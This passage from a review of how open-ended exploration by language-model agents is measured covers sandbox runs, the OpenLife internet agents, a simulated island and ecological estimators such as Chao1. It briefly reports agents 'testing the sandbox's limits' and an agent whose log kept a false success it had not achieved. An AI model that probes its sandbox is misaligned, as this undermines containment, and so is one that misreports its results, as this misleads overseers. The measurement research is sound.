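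Each of ten models ran 15 times with every combination of the four folders and four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three prompts were open-ended ("Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do", and "You have no assigned task"), and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files. The researchers compared these runs with 1,000 runs of the same models under the same prompts from Kozachek's earlier benchmark, where the sandbox held only two files beyond the introductory ones.

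A program then used fixed rules to give each turn a single main label. For example, running Python code could trigger the label "code execution", whatever the code was for.

| Label | Share of all 93,594 turns |
|---|---|
| Exploring the environment | 84.1% |
| Reflection | 6.2% |
| Creating an artifact, such as a report | 3.7% |
| Code execution | 3.0% |
| Setting itself a task | 1.1% |
| Finishing or refusing | 1.0% |
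| Testing the sandbox's limits | 0.7% |
| Invalid action | 0.2% |
| Communication | under 0.1% |

Rules like these are cheap and repeatable, and they don't require a second language model as a judge. All 2,400 runs cost about $120.

In 96.9% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, the agent opened records beyond the introductory files, but it produced an artifact or a self-chosen task in only 18.7%. Classified by final outcome, 80.3% of the runs were "idle", meaning that the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In another 2.7%, the agent read at least five records and stopped. It wrote only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file, in 6.3% of runs, something that agreed with the records in 9.3%, and something that contradicted them in 1.4%.

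An agent counts as "idle" if it writes nothing down, even if it opened every record and compared them all. Some agents also seem to have been waiting. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in the nearly empty sandbox. It had no action for asking anyone, so waiting appears in the log as doing nothing.

The explicit task had the opposite effect, narrowing what these agents looked at. When they were given a summary to write, 86.0% of runs produced something, but only half of them opened the records.

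### What a turn labelled "exploration" contains

The agents were less exploratory than the 84.1% suggests. Just 7.9% of all turns went on opening a record for the first time, compared with 27.3% on re-reading files the agent had already read and 12.0% on introductory files. The rest of the 84.1%, about 37% of all turns, presumably consists largely of listing folders. In one typical run, Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders.

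First reads of records make up 7.9% of 93,594 turns, or about 7,400. Even if all of them came from open-ended runs, agents would have opened only about four records per run, in folders that held nine to eleven. The true number could be somewhat higher, because each turn has only one main label and some first reads may be labeled as reflection. Still, four new records in a run of up to 50 turns describes breadth more usefully than the 84.1% figure.

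Exploration share can even rank an agent that explores broadly below one that explores narrowly. Suppose two agents have fifty turns each. One reads ten different records in ten turns and spends the other forty writing about them, while the other reads a single record fifty times. The first has an exploration share of 20% and the second has 100%.

Pooling turns from many runs adds to the problem, because long runs count for more. In the waterway folder, Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, said its understanding was complete, and finished at turn 9. Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns. It read the README on turn 1 and opened it again on turn 50. The more repetitive run contributes over five times as many turns to the pooled table.

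Calculating the entropy of the labels doesn't help much. The nine shares in the table give an effective number of about 2.0 activities. Splitting exploration into the four parts above (re-reading, introductory files, first reads and the rest) raises this to 5.6, although the agents' behavior is the same. Neither number shows how many files they opened. A fixed list also limits the effective number to the number of labels, here nine, as Cloos and colleagues warned.

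Ye and colleagues avoided some of this in the text environments from the previous section by reporting the number of steps separately from the share of checkpoints reached. An agent that keeps rereading a file then gets a high step count but no extra coverage. Researchers could do the same with these folders by listing the files and levers in advance and counting how many each agent reached.

Agents that reach something often do nothing with it. In 72% of open-ended runs, the agent named at least one lever in its reasoning, but it worked on one in only 4.3%. These figures exclude the Claude model, whose version changed between experiments. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) found a similar gap in agents that had a task and could come across a ready-made solution to it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they discovered the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used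 it in only 37 to 50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, agents were shown documentation saying that a command returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. A measure based only on what appeared on the agent's screen would count all of these agents as having made the discovery.

### Do the rankings carry over?

If some models are broader explorers than others, their ranking should be similar in different environments. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked their ten models in the nearly empty sandbox and again in the four folders. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

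| Measure | Rank correlation between the two environments |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that finish deliberately | 0.87 |
| Re-reading turns per run | 0.81 |
| Share of runs that produce something | 0.79 |
| Turns spent testing the sandbox's limits | 0.64 |
| Share of runs that read beyond the introductory files | 0.19 |

The published rates for each model suggest that a test in an empty sandbox can identify the few models most likely to produce something in a workplace, but predicts little about the rest. Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 4 held the top three places in both environments. Six of the other seven models produced nothing in the empty sandbox, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. One of the six, Qwen2.5-7B, produced something in 18.3% of its runs in the workplace folders. Recalculated for the seven models outside the top three, the correlation between the two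 environments is about 0.20.

Productive agents didn't always produce interesting work. Apertus produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs in the folders, but 52% of its runs ended with only boilerplate.

The figure for reading, 0.19, may be low partly because the measures in both settings were too coarse. The empty sandbox had only two files to read beyond the introduction, and nearly every run in the folders read something, so the models had little room to differ. Counting the distinct records read in each run would separate the models better than noting only whether the run read any. The researchers did count re-reading turn by turn, and that habit carried over well from the empty sandbox to the folders.

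Pooled over all ten models, agents produced something in 18.7% of runs in the folders and 16.0% in the empty sandbox, a difference that could be chance. In the folders, they re-read more (17.7 turns per run instead of 13.9) and tested the sandbox's limits less (0.34 turns instead of 0.87). The effect on output varied by model. The share of runs that produced something was 22 percentage points higher in the folders for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 points lower for Llama.

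### Changing a sentence in the prompt

To test the effect of wording, the researchers gave Llama and Qwen four rewordings of the prompt with the same meaning, such as "It is entirely up to you what you do". The kind of files each model wrote hardly changed. Llama's contained only boilerplate, while Qwen's always contained something more. But how often the models behaved in certain ways changed a great deal. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of its runs, depending on the folder and the wording. In the education folder, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all of them under another. Each combination of model, folder and wording had only ten runs, but a difference between none and all is too large to be due to chance.

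Pointing the agents towards the files had little effect, except on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 600 further runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", the models other than Claude produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% before. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4 by then, worked on a lever in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of them.

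Some agents may explore more broadly when directly invited to choose a goal. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers five days in which a message encouraged each agent in a group to pick its own goal, instead of the weekly goal they were used to receiving. According to the page's summary, their projects ranged from generative art to news digests. But nobody ran the same agents with a vaguer message, so the variety could just as well come from the models, the company of other agents or the months of earlier goals.

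Results can vary even when the prompt stays the same. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the "Do what you want" runs in the budget folder, the new production ranking correlated with the old one at 0.85, but Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100% and Apertus's from 73% to 100%. With 15 runs per model, a 20-point difference between two agents is weak evidence that they behave differently.

### When raters agree on the label

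Labels need a check that different people would apply them in the same way. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label dominates. If two raters each randomly labeled 84% of turns as exploration, they would agree on whether a turn was exploration about 73% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% would then give a κ of only 0.63.

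In Kozachek's earlier benchmark, four raters reached a high κ of 0.88 on the labels for the empty sandbox. For the folders, seven practitioners with doctorates in information systems labelled 30 runs, and so did a language model using the same instructions. Their agreement with the model was above 0.9 on four labels, including exploration.

This agreement shows that people can recognise a turn of exploration, including very easy cases such as a re-read of the README, but not that the label measures breadth. Agreement was much lower when two practitioners rated the substance of the same written file on a five-point scale (κ = 0.36), which is closer to judging whether the activity was worth anything. The researchers therefore checked files against the records instead of relying on quality ratings.

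The study also provides limited evidence about current agents because it tested mostly small or older models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini, partly to fit an academic budget. The two Claude models already behaved differently from most of the others, so the 80.3% figure for idle runs may not hold for stronger models. Testing stronger models would not remove the measurement problems, because their turns can be just as hard to interpret from a label.

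### Twelve weeks on the open internet

Fifty turns may also be too few for an agent to develop any interests. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with access to websites, social media, code and payment services. A timer woke the agents regularly. They kept long-term memories and rewrote the files describing who they were. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used a local Gemma model.

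The agents had no assigned task, but the researchers gave them a reason to earn money. Every call to the model cost money from a budget, and an agent that ran out would stop. None earned enough to keep going, so after some weeks the researchers paid each a basic income of $15 a day. One agent eventually sold a book of its essays for $5. Another composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third made animations out of text characters.

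Masumori and colleagues measured how much the agents did on their own initiative by classifying about 10,500 Discord messages. A message counted as a reaction if someone had written in the preceding 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Nearly all messages were reactions at first, but later most were spontaneous.

The share of posts that count as spontaneous depends on how busy the channel is. Suppose an agent posts at times unrelated to anyone else's messages, which arrive at random at a rate of r per hour. The chance that nobody has written in the last 15 minutes is e^(−r/4), so 14% of the agent's posts count as spontaneous at eight messages an hour and 78% at one message an hour, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. A reply that takes 20 minutes also counts as spontaneous. Total message volume fell after the basic income began, which would help keep the spontaneous share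 high.

A change to the prompt is another likely cause of the earlier rise. In late April the researchers removed a default instruction telling the agents that they had no independent goals, stopped having them stay silent unless addressed, and began describing them as artificial life. Spontaneous activity climbed steeply afterwards. Masumori and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effect of this change from the agents' own development.

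Their second measure asks whether the agents became different from one another. An embedding model turned each piece of self-directed text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lay close together. The researchers then calculated a silhouette score, which for each text is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the same agent's other texts, and b is the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, s is 0.2. The average score started near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above where it began. In Discord conversation it stayed near zero, so the agents differed in what they did alone and sounded alike when they talked.

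A rising silhouette score does not necessarily mean that agents are exploring more broadly. The score rises when the agents move apart, which increases b, but also when each agent's texts become more alike, which reduces a. If b stays at 0.5 and an agent narrows its interests until a falls from 0.4 to 0.2, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Six agents that each wrote about a single, different subject would score very well. An evaluator would have to report a and b separately to tell these cases apart, since a reflects how varied a single agent's activity is.

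## What was measured when language-model agents were left on a simulated island?

Cloos and colleagues built a small simulated world in which they could record everything an agent did. It is an island about 110 metres across, with raised platforms of various heights. The highest point is a column called the Spire, followed by the Peak. The agent can use twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. If the rock strikes with enough force, up to eight new cubes appear.

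The agent, Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant with a simulated body. Its six commands are to move to a position, jump, stop, pick up an object, place it, and throw it. The program returns text that lists the position, size and colour of every object on the island. Because Eko observes the whole island from the start, measures of how widely it explores have to count what it does rather than what it has observed.

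Every hour, the program restores the island and clears the agent's conversation. It keeps only the agent's folder, which contains a log of past events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent has written. Whenever the agent stops, it receives an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wants. The researchers added the hourly reset because agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. A thirty-hour run is therefore closer to thirty one-hour runs linked by the saved folder, and it can't show how long an agent would stay active without resets.

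| Model | Agents | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with a shorter prompt | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 5 | 30 |

### Activities, techniques and places

The researchers watched replays and then drew up a list of 25 activities in five categories: building, ground patterns, sports, climbing and experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcript of every hour, divided it into spans and gave each span one label, which could be an activity from the list, work on files, rest or a technical interruption. This produced a timeline for each agent.

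The coding model merged any span shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring span. If an agent bowls for four minutes between two long spells of tower building, its timeline contains no bowling. An agent that changes activity every two minutes would look much steadier than it is.

The researchers used the timelines to count how many different labels each agent had collected by each point in the run. This count is a form of coverage, and it can't exceed 25 because the list has only 25 labels. When the count stops rising, the agent may have stopped trying new things, or it may be doing new things that the list doesn't distinguish.

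For a second count, the same model read each agent's final memory files and checked which of 20 listed activities and techniques the agent had recorded. Of the 13 main agents, 12 recorded combining jumping and moving to get onto a higher platform, eight recorded climbing the Spire, and seven recorded jumping before a throw. Replays confirm that eight agents reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30.

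GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had a much narrower range. Only one of the five GPT agents recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded a ground pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT agents' notes also grew more slowly, which could lower a count based on memory, but their timelines also suggest a narrower range, since they spent more of their time resting or working on files. Each model ran in a different coding program, so the comparison isn't purely between models. The list may also favour Claude if the researchers drew it up mainly from Claude's runs.

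The last measure is a map of where each agent's body spent its time. The maps differ greatly between two agents that started with the same model, island and instructions.

### Why agent 12 stayed on the ground

Agent 9 climbed the Spire in hour 2 by standing on a rock and two cubes. It spent most of hour 4 spelling its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop in hour 10, and set up cubes as bowling pins in hour 11. In hour 13 it tested how jumping affects a throw. Agent 12 spent most of its run arranging objects on the ground and never stepped onto a raised platform.

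According to its notes, agent 12 avoided heights because it believed it could barely jump, though the map alone might suggest a lack of interest. It had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by only about 0.02 metres, and later told itself not to waste time on climbing. When agent 1 measured its own jump, its body rose by more than six units. Agent 12 had probably checked its height at the wrong moment.

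So two agents can have equally narrow maps because one prefers the ground and the other wrongly believes it can't leave. An evaluator could tell these cases apart by deleting the false note and letting the agent run freely again. Cloos and colleagues deleted notes from some agents' memories but then assigned those agents goals, so the experiments don't show how a false belief affects free exploration.

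### Resting and coming back

In hour 17, agent 9 built a spiral galaxy out of cubes, wrote that it was resting at its edge, and answered the next automatic messages with a single dot. The timelines label such periods as resting because the agents often describe them as deliberate breaks. But an agent with nothing further to do can't end the run, and a dot is about the shortest reply it can give. The dots could also come from a lack of ideas or a model's habit of finishing its turn, and the agent's own description is the only evidence that favours a deliberate pause.

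The agents also returned to earlier activities in new forms, and a return rate would not measure these changes. In hour 6, Agent 1 first tried to throw a block and catch it, and missed every time. In hour 9 it threw the block, walked away and came back in time to catch it. It returned to juggling in five later hours, with higher throws and more objects, and in hour 28 it had a block, the rock and the ring in the air together.

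Some of the repetition comes from the experiment itself. The program clears the island every hour, so an agent whose goal is a tower has to build it again. Each session also starts with empty ground, which suits an agent that tends to draw.

Agent 12 made a ground drawing in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it reviewed a list of what it had already made, then chose a shape that wasn't on it. The drawings included a letter, a spiral, a heart, an anchor, a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat.

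### One activity or twenty-five?

Whether agent 12 explored broadly depends on how finely an evaluator codes these drawings. If the coding model labels one of the 25 as a letter, one as a spiral and the other 23 as drawings, agent 12 gets three labels. An invented agent that spends five sessions each on the same tower, star, bowling game, climb and throwing experiment would get five.

| What counts as a different activity | Agent 12's drawings | Invented agent |
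|---|---|---|
| One of the five broad categories | 1 | 5 |
| One of the 25 labels | 3 | 5 |
| The exact subject or exercise | 25 | 5 |

The invented agent is broader by the first two counts, and agent 12 is broader by the third. The gap in the middle row widens when evenness is taken into account, because nearly all of agent 12's sessions share one label and its effective number of labels is only 1.4.

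The coarse counts are better for an evaluator who wants to know how much of the island the agent investigated. Every drawing used the same twelve cubes and the ring, and required the same carrying and placing on flat ground. The agent didn't have to learn on the island what anchors and butterflies look like, so the variety of subjects is weak evidence of what it found out there. But only the fine count would distinguish this agent from one that drew the same heart twenty-five times, which would get the same score in the first row.

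The same question applies to Agent 9, which also made a different ground pattern every hour from hour 15 to hour 30, including a sundial, a star and several constellations. Agent 9 was the more adventurous of the pair, but measured by the broad categories, it also became narrow in the second half of its run.

### Counting episodes of play

Cloos and colleagues also looked for four behavioural signs of play, taken from classic studies of people and animals:

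- the agent follows unnecessary rules of its own
- it returns to a finished activity in a changed form
- it treats objects as something else
- it sets itself goals but readily changes or drops them

Agent 1 tried to hop around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. Agent 10 built a clock face and went to stand in it at 16:00 as the hour hand. The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoy these activities.

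A language-model judge searched the thirty-hour runs for episodes that showed at least one of the signs. An episode counted only if it included physical activity on the island, so just talking about a game didn't qualify.

| Model | Agents | Episodes | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

This count has no upper limit because the judge describes each episode in its own words, but the judge didn't divide activities into episodes consistently. It counted agent 1's juggling, spread over seven different hours, as a single episode. It split agent 13's games of throwing blocks into the ring into at least four, and counted one of agent 12's drawings, a fish, as a separate episode. Splitting the same behaviour differently could change the averages considerably.

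A separate analysis covered the first ten hours of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku runs. The judge, Claude Opus 5, compared one run from each model without seeing the models' names and rated every episode from 0 to 100 on each sign. The researchers then added up the ratings. Opus agents' totals were about five times those of Haiku agents on each sign. The total reflects both the number of episodes and their strength, so ten episodes rated 50 count the same as five rated 100. It also does not measure breadth, since an agent could score well by spending all ten hours inventing new rules for ball games.

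### What the agents had learned after thirty hours

To test whether the experience was useful, the researchers gave each of the 13 main agents four goals, with one hour and a fresh island per goal. They gave the same goals to 13 agents with blank memory files. Both groups used the same model, so any advantage had to come from the main agents' notes.

| Goal | After thirty hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
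| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Every tower was higher than 4 blocks |

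Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent that builds more must know how to make cubes with the rock. Most of the main agents had discovered how to do this during their free time. One inexperienced agent discovered it by accident during the test, after saying that two towers were the maximum.

Thirty hours of experience helped with three of the four goals. It's unclear whether free choice or breadth made it helpful, because no group spent thirty hours on assigned practice and the researchers didn't compare broad agents with narrow ones.

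Deleting particular notes gives more direct evidence of what the agents had learned. The researchers chose three agents, erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's files, and ran the original and edited versions five times on every goal.

| Agent | Erased knowledge | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock makes cubes | Fell from six towers to two on average |
| 1 | Jumping before a throw sends the object higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire |
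| 7 | Cubes stack better when thrown than when placed (false) | Built taller towers |

Agent 2's scores on the other goals didn't change, which suggests that the erasure removed one skill without weakening the agent in general. Agent 1 put more objects on the Spire without its throwing technique, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. So a useful discovery can lower the score on a task where the agent applies it badly. The five runs of each version repeat the test on one agent's notes, so they give little evidence of how often such effects would occur in other agents.

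### A discovery that no checklist would have contained

The technique that agent 1 lost in this experiment was unknown to the researchers before the runs. In the simulator, an object's speed and direction on release follow the rule

object's velocity = chosen throw + fixed upward boost + 0.35 × body's velocity

The last term makes a throw go higher when the body is rising and lower when the body is falling. A coding model added this term without being asked when it wrote the island's program.

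Agent 1 already had a height of 19.55 for a block thrown from a standing position. It predicted about 26 for a throw during a jump and measured 32.24. It then reasoned that if the block inherits the body's motion, a throw on the way down should end up lower than a standing one. The result was 16.27, which was lower, as predicted.

Six of the 13 main agents found and tested this effect. Three did so within ten hours, while none of the 13 Sonnet or 13 Haiku agents did in the same time, but this difference is too small to rank the models by. An evaluator who had listed the island's secrets in advance, based on its design, would have given no credit for finding this effect. The researchers could include it because they wrote their list after watching the agents. However, such a list fits the behaviour of the agents they watched better than that of other agents.

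### When notes make an agent worse

The two four-block towers in the test were lower than any tower built by an agent with no experience. Cloos and colleagues suspected that false notes were responsible. Agent 7 had noted that placing cubes doesn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead, and its towers improved once that note was gone. On their project page, Cloos and colleagues report that a false belief about placing blocks cut one agent's tower count about tenfold. In the tests, Agent 12 kept its mistaken belief about jumping and again stayed off the platforms.

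Agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none. The researchers suggest letting agents share what they have found. Sharing could correct an isolated error, but it might also make the agents more alike.

An agent's notes can be wrong about its own activities as well as about the island. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks, then ran a longer test that reported fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds. It noticed that this was impossible, since a thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. The agent added a wait and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It corrected its file of techniques, but the false success stayed in the event log, where agents may only add entries. An evaluator who counts achievements from such a log has to read the later corrections too.

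### How much came from the prompt?

*Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) quotes Cloos as wanting as few constraints as possible. But the main agents received a character description that included a statement that they love exploring and the sentences "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily."

The five Opus agents with the shorter prompt ran without this description, and the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities recorded in the agents' notes. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the description and still explored much less. The description therefore seems neither necessary for Opus to explore broadly nor enough to make other models do so.

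However, a test with only five agents could easily miss a moderate effect. An activity that 8 of 13 agents take up would appear in about three of five. If removing the description halved its popularity, one or two of the five would still take it up, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The shorter prompt also wasn't neutral, because the memory files still came with instructions to separate tested facts from hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. These instructions may have encouraged the agents to experiment, and experiments are one of the five categories the researchers counted.

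The labelling also depends on Claude models. Opus 4.7 labelled the transcripts of agents that ran on Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 scored play for all three Claude models. Removing the models' names doesn't remove their writing style, so a judge might still favour activity that its own family of models describes well. Cloos and colleagues limited this risk by making the judge of play rely on physical actions, but they don't report how often human raters would agree with its labels. Replays can show, for example, whether an agent stood on the Spire, but not whether a row of cubes is a drawing, a monument or a failed wall, because that depends largely on what the agent wrote while building it.

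## How can two agents be compared when neither has a score to maximise?

Cloos and colleagues compared three models' play on the island over only the first ten hours, because two of the models had run no longer than that. Unequal experience is the most obvious flaw a comparison can have. An evaluator also has to know what an agent acting at random would have found, whether a different state abstraction would change the result, and how much the result varies between runs. These questions need answers before the evaluator decides how to combine several measures into a verdict.

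### Unequal experience

An agent that takes more steps usually sees more states, so raw counts from a long log and a short one aren't comparable. Ecologists face the same problem when one trap catches 5,000 insects and another catches 500, and their standard remedy is rarefaction. The evaluator draws n steps at random from the longer log, where n is the length of the shorter one, counts the distinct states among them, and repeats this many times to get an average. A formula gives nearly the same answer:

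expected number of states in n steps ≈ Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))ⁿ]

where p(s) is the share of steps the agent spent in state s.

The choice of n can decide which agent ranks higher. Gotelli and Colwell (2001), in *Quantifying biodiversity*, note that the curves for two communities may cross if one is more even than the other. The curves cross for the two agents from the section on counting visits, where A spent 91% of its 1,000 steps in one of ten rooms and B divided its time evenly among five.

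| Steps drawn | Rooms expected for A | Rooms expected for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 57 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

The unit of effort also matters. Gotelli and Colwell imagine a young forest with more tree species per plot than an old one. The young forest also has more stems per plot, and it may have fewer species per stem. In the same way, an agent that dies early in Crafter may see fewer states per game than another agent but more per step. With language-model agents, an evaluator could equalise steps, hours, tokens or money, and the choice may change the ranking.

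Rarefaction also ignores the order of the steps. If agent B stayed in one room for its first 200 steps, its first 57 steps covered one room, but 57 steps drawn at random from the whole log will almost certainly cover all five. Gotelli and Colwell warn that when finds come in clumps, drawing individuals overestimates what less effort would have found, and they generally prefer to draw whole samples. For an agent, a sample could be an episode or a separate run. If each agent has only one long run, cutting the longer log to the length of the shorter one is safer.

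Even equal effort can be unfair. A thousand steps may show everything a narrow agent does but only a fraction of what a broad one does, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* therefore compares plant samples at equal completeness. For an agent, completeness is the share of its future steps that would fall in states it has already visited, if it carried on in the same way. The usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

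completeness ≈ 1 − (states visited exactly once / steps)

so a log of 1,000 steps with 20 such states is about 98% complete. The evaluator shortens the more complete log until the two match. This compares how much the agents tend to do, and no longer how quickly they find it.

### Estimating the states an agent has missed

The Chao1 estimator goes further and estimates how many states the agent would eventually reach:

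estimated total = S + f₁² / (2·f₂)

Here S is the number of states seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. To see why this works, suppose there are K rare states, each with an average of λ visits in a log of this length. If visits are independent, about Ke^(−λ) of them get no visit, Kλe^(−λ) get one and Kλ²e^(−λ)/2 get two. Putting the last two numbers into f₁²/(2·f₂) gives Ke^(−λ), the number with no visit. If some states are rarer than others, the formula underestimates the number missed. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound. If no state has exactly two visits, they replace the last term with roughly f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

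Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026), in *StateCraft*, applied the formula to a program that clicked its way through a file manager to collect training data. In 586,210 actions it saw 5,615 distinct states, 890 of them once and 530 twice:

5,615 + 890² / (2 × 530) = 5,615 + 747 ≈ 6,362

By this estimate, the program had seen about 88% of the states it could be expected to find. In a separate calculation over 60 sessions, however, it had opened on average only 9.6% of the folders, and the share fell from 63% at the top level to about 1% at the seventh. Chao1 extrapolates from how this program behaves, and the program rarely opened deeply nested folders. An agent with narrow habits can therefore come close to its estimated total while leaving most of the environment unexplored.

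### When each step depends on the last

Both estimates assume that visits are independent. But an agent's next state depends on its current one, and Venturoli and colleagues warn that this limits how their estimate can be interpreted.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (*Just Wing It*, 2024) prove that this error can be permanent for a "sticky" process, which usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a random state. Suppose an agent stays put 99% of the time and otherwise jumps to one of a million rooms at random. In 10,000 steps it makes about 100 jumps and sees about 100 rooms, so nearly every further jump would lead somewhere new. But because it typically stays in a room for many steps, and each step counts as a visit, only about one room has exactly one visit and about one has exactly two. The completeness estimate is then 99.99%, and the Chao1 estimate of the total is about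 100 rooms instead of a million.

One remedy is to leave out a window of neighbouring steps before checking whether a state also occurs elsewhere in the log. The window has to be long enough that where the agent was at the start has little effect on where it is at the end. A rougher remedy is to count arrivals instead of steps, which raises the Chao1 estimate in this example to about 5,000.

Novelty-seeking agents cause the opposite error. An agent that enters each of a building's 100 rooms exactly once has f₁ = 100 and f₂ = 0. Chao1 then estimates about 5,000 rooms, although the building has only 100. So the formula doesn't even give a reliable minimum for an agent that avoids places it knows, or for one whose policy changes as it learns.

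A method from software testing can detect such trouble. Testers who use fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs, have much the same problem when they estimate how much code a fuzzer could still reach. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose grouping the inputs into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 or 60 minutes, and recalculating the estimate for each length. A reliable estimate should stay about the same. The sticky agent's estimate fails this test. If the evaluator records only which rooms appear in each block of 1,000 steps, about 91 rooms appear in only one block and nine in two, and the estimate jumps from 100 to more than 500.

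### What would chance have found?

Whether twenty new states is a lot depends on how many an agent without any curiosity would have reached. An inactive agent shows how many states the environment produces by itself. If a screen includes a clock and each minute counts as a new state, an agent that does nothing reaches 60 states an hour. A random agent shows what undirected activity achieves. If the random agent ranks first, as it did for entropy in Minecraft, the state abstraction is probably counting noise.

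How an agent compares with a random baseline depends on what "random" means. Venturoli and colleagues simulated walks of 300 steps on a map of the file manager built from their recordings. A policy that mixed mouse movements with clicks at random points on the screen reached 7.1 states on average. One that clicked a random point at every step reached 16.1, and one that picked at random among the buttons, folders and other elements on the screen reached 36.8. An agent that reached 20 states would have nearly three times the first figure but about half the last. The fairest baseline chooses at random from the same actions the agent has. For a language-model agent that can issue only valid commands, that baseline draws valid commands at random.

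Chance also changes during a run. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, let five language models choose laboratory experiments in batches, with results looked up in existing datasets. The models had a goal, to find the best-performing combination of ingredients, but the researchers measured their exploration separately:

- novelty is the share of ingredients in which a proposal differs from the most similar experiment already tried
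- rarity is how improbable its ingredients are, given how often each has appeared so far
- coverage gain is the share of all possible ingredients that a batch includes for the first time

As the history grows, novelty and coverage gain fall for any agent, because there is less left to try. The researchers therefore report

excess = agent's value − average value of a random draw from the untried experiments

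given the same history. Zero means chance, and a negative value means less exploration than chance. Suppose one ingredient has ten options and a model picks an untried option half the time. When one option has been used, a random draw picks a new one about 90% of the time, so the model's excess is −0.4. When eight have been used, chance gives about 20% and the excess is +0.3. The raw rate of 50% would hide this change.

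The correction makes it possible to test a statement such as "I will explore" against what the model then picks. The models mentioned exploration in their written reasoning in 92% of cases. But after a further adjustment for the stage of the run, among models that reasoned without a statistical tool, how strongly they stated the intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their picks were.

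An excess is still hard to compare across environments, because the largest possible excess differs. Calculating it also requires a list of everything untried, which exists for a grid of ingredients but not for the web. On the web, an evaluator could restart a random agent from the same saved situation and see what it finds in the same number of steps.

### How the state abstraction can reverse a ranking

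Two agents browse an online shop for 40 steps each. Agent C looks at twelve products. Agent D opens the search page, the basket, the settings, the returns form, the help page and one product.

| What counts as one state | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| An exact screenshot, including a running clock | 40 | 40 |
| A web address | 12 | 6 |
| A type of page | 1 | 6 |

The first rule splits states so finely that the agents tie. Merging screenshots by address puts C ahead, and merging addresses by page type puts D ahead. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species and involves the same choice of what to count, since the evaluator can count either the statements that the test inputs run or the paths they take through the program.

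False splits do even more harm when the evaluator extrapolates. Chiu and Chao compared viruses from pig faeces and reclaimed water using sequencing data, in which reading errors can make a known type look like a new one seen once. The formula for the Chao1 estimate squares the number of types seen once, so these errors inflate the estimate greatly.

| | Pig faeces | Reclaimed water |
|---|---|---|
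| Types observed | 8,833 | 8,739 |
| Chao1 estimate | 62,057 | 70,299 |
| Chao1 estimate after correcting the false splits | 10,261 | 7,134 |

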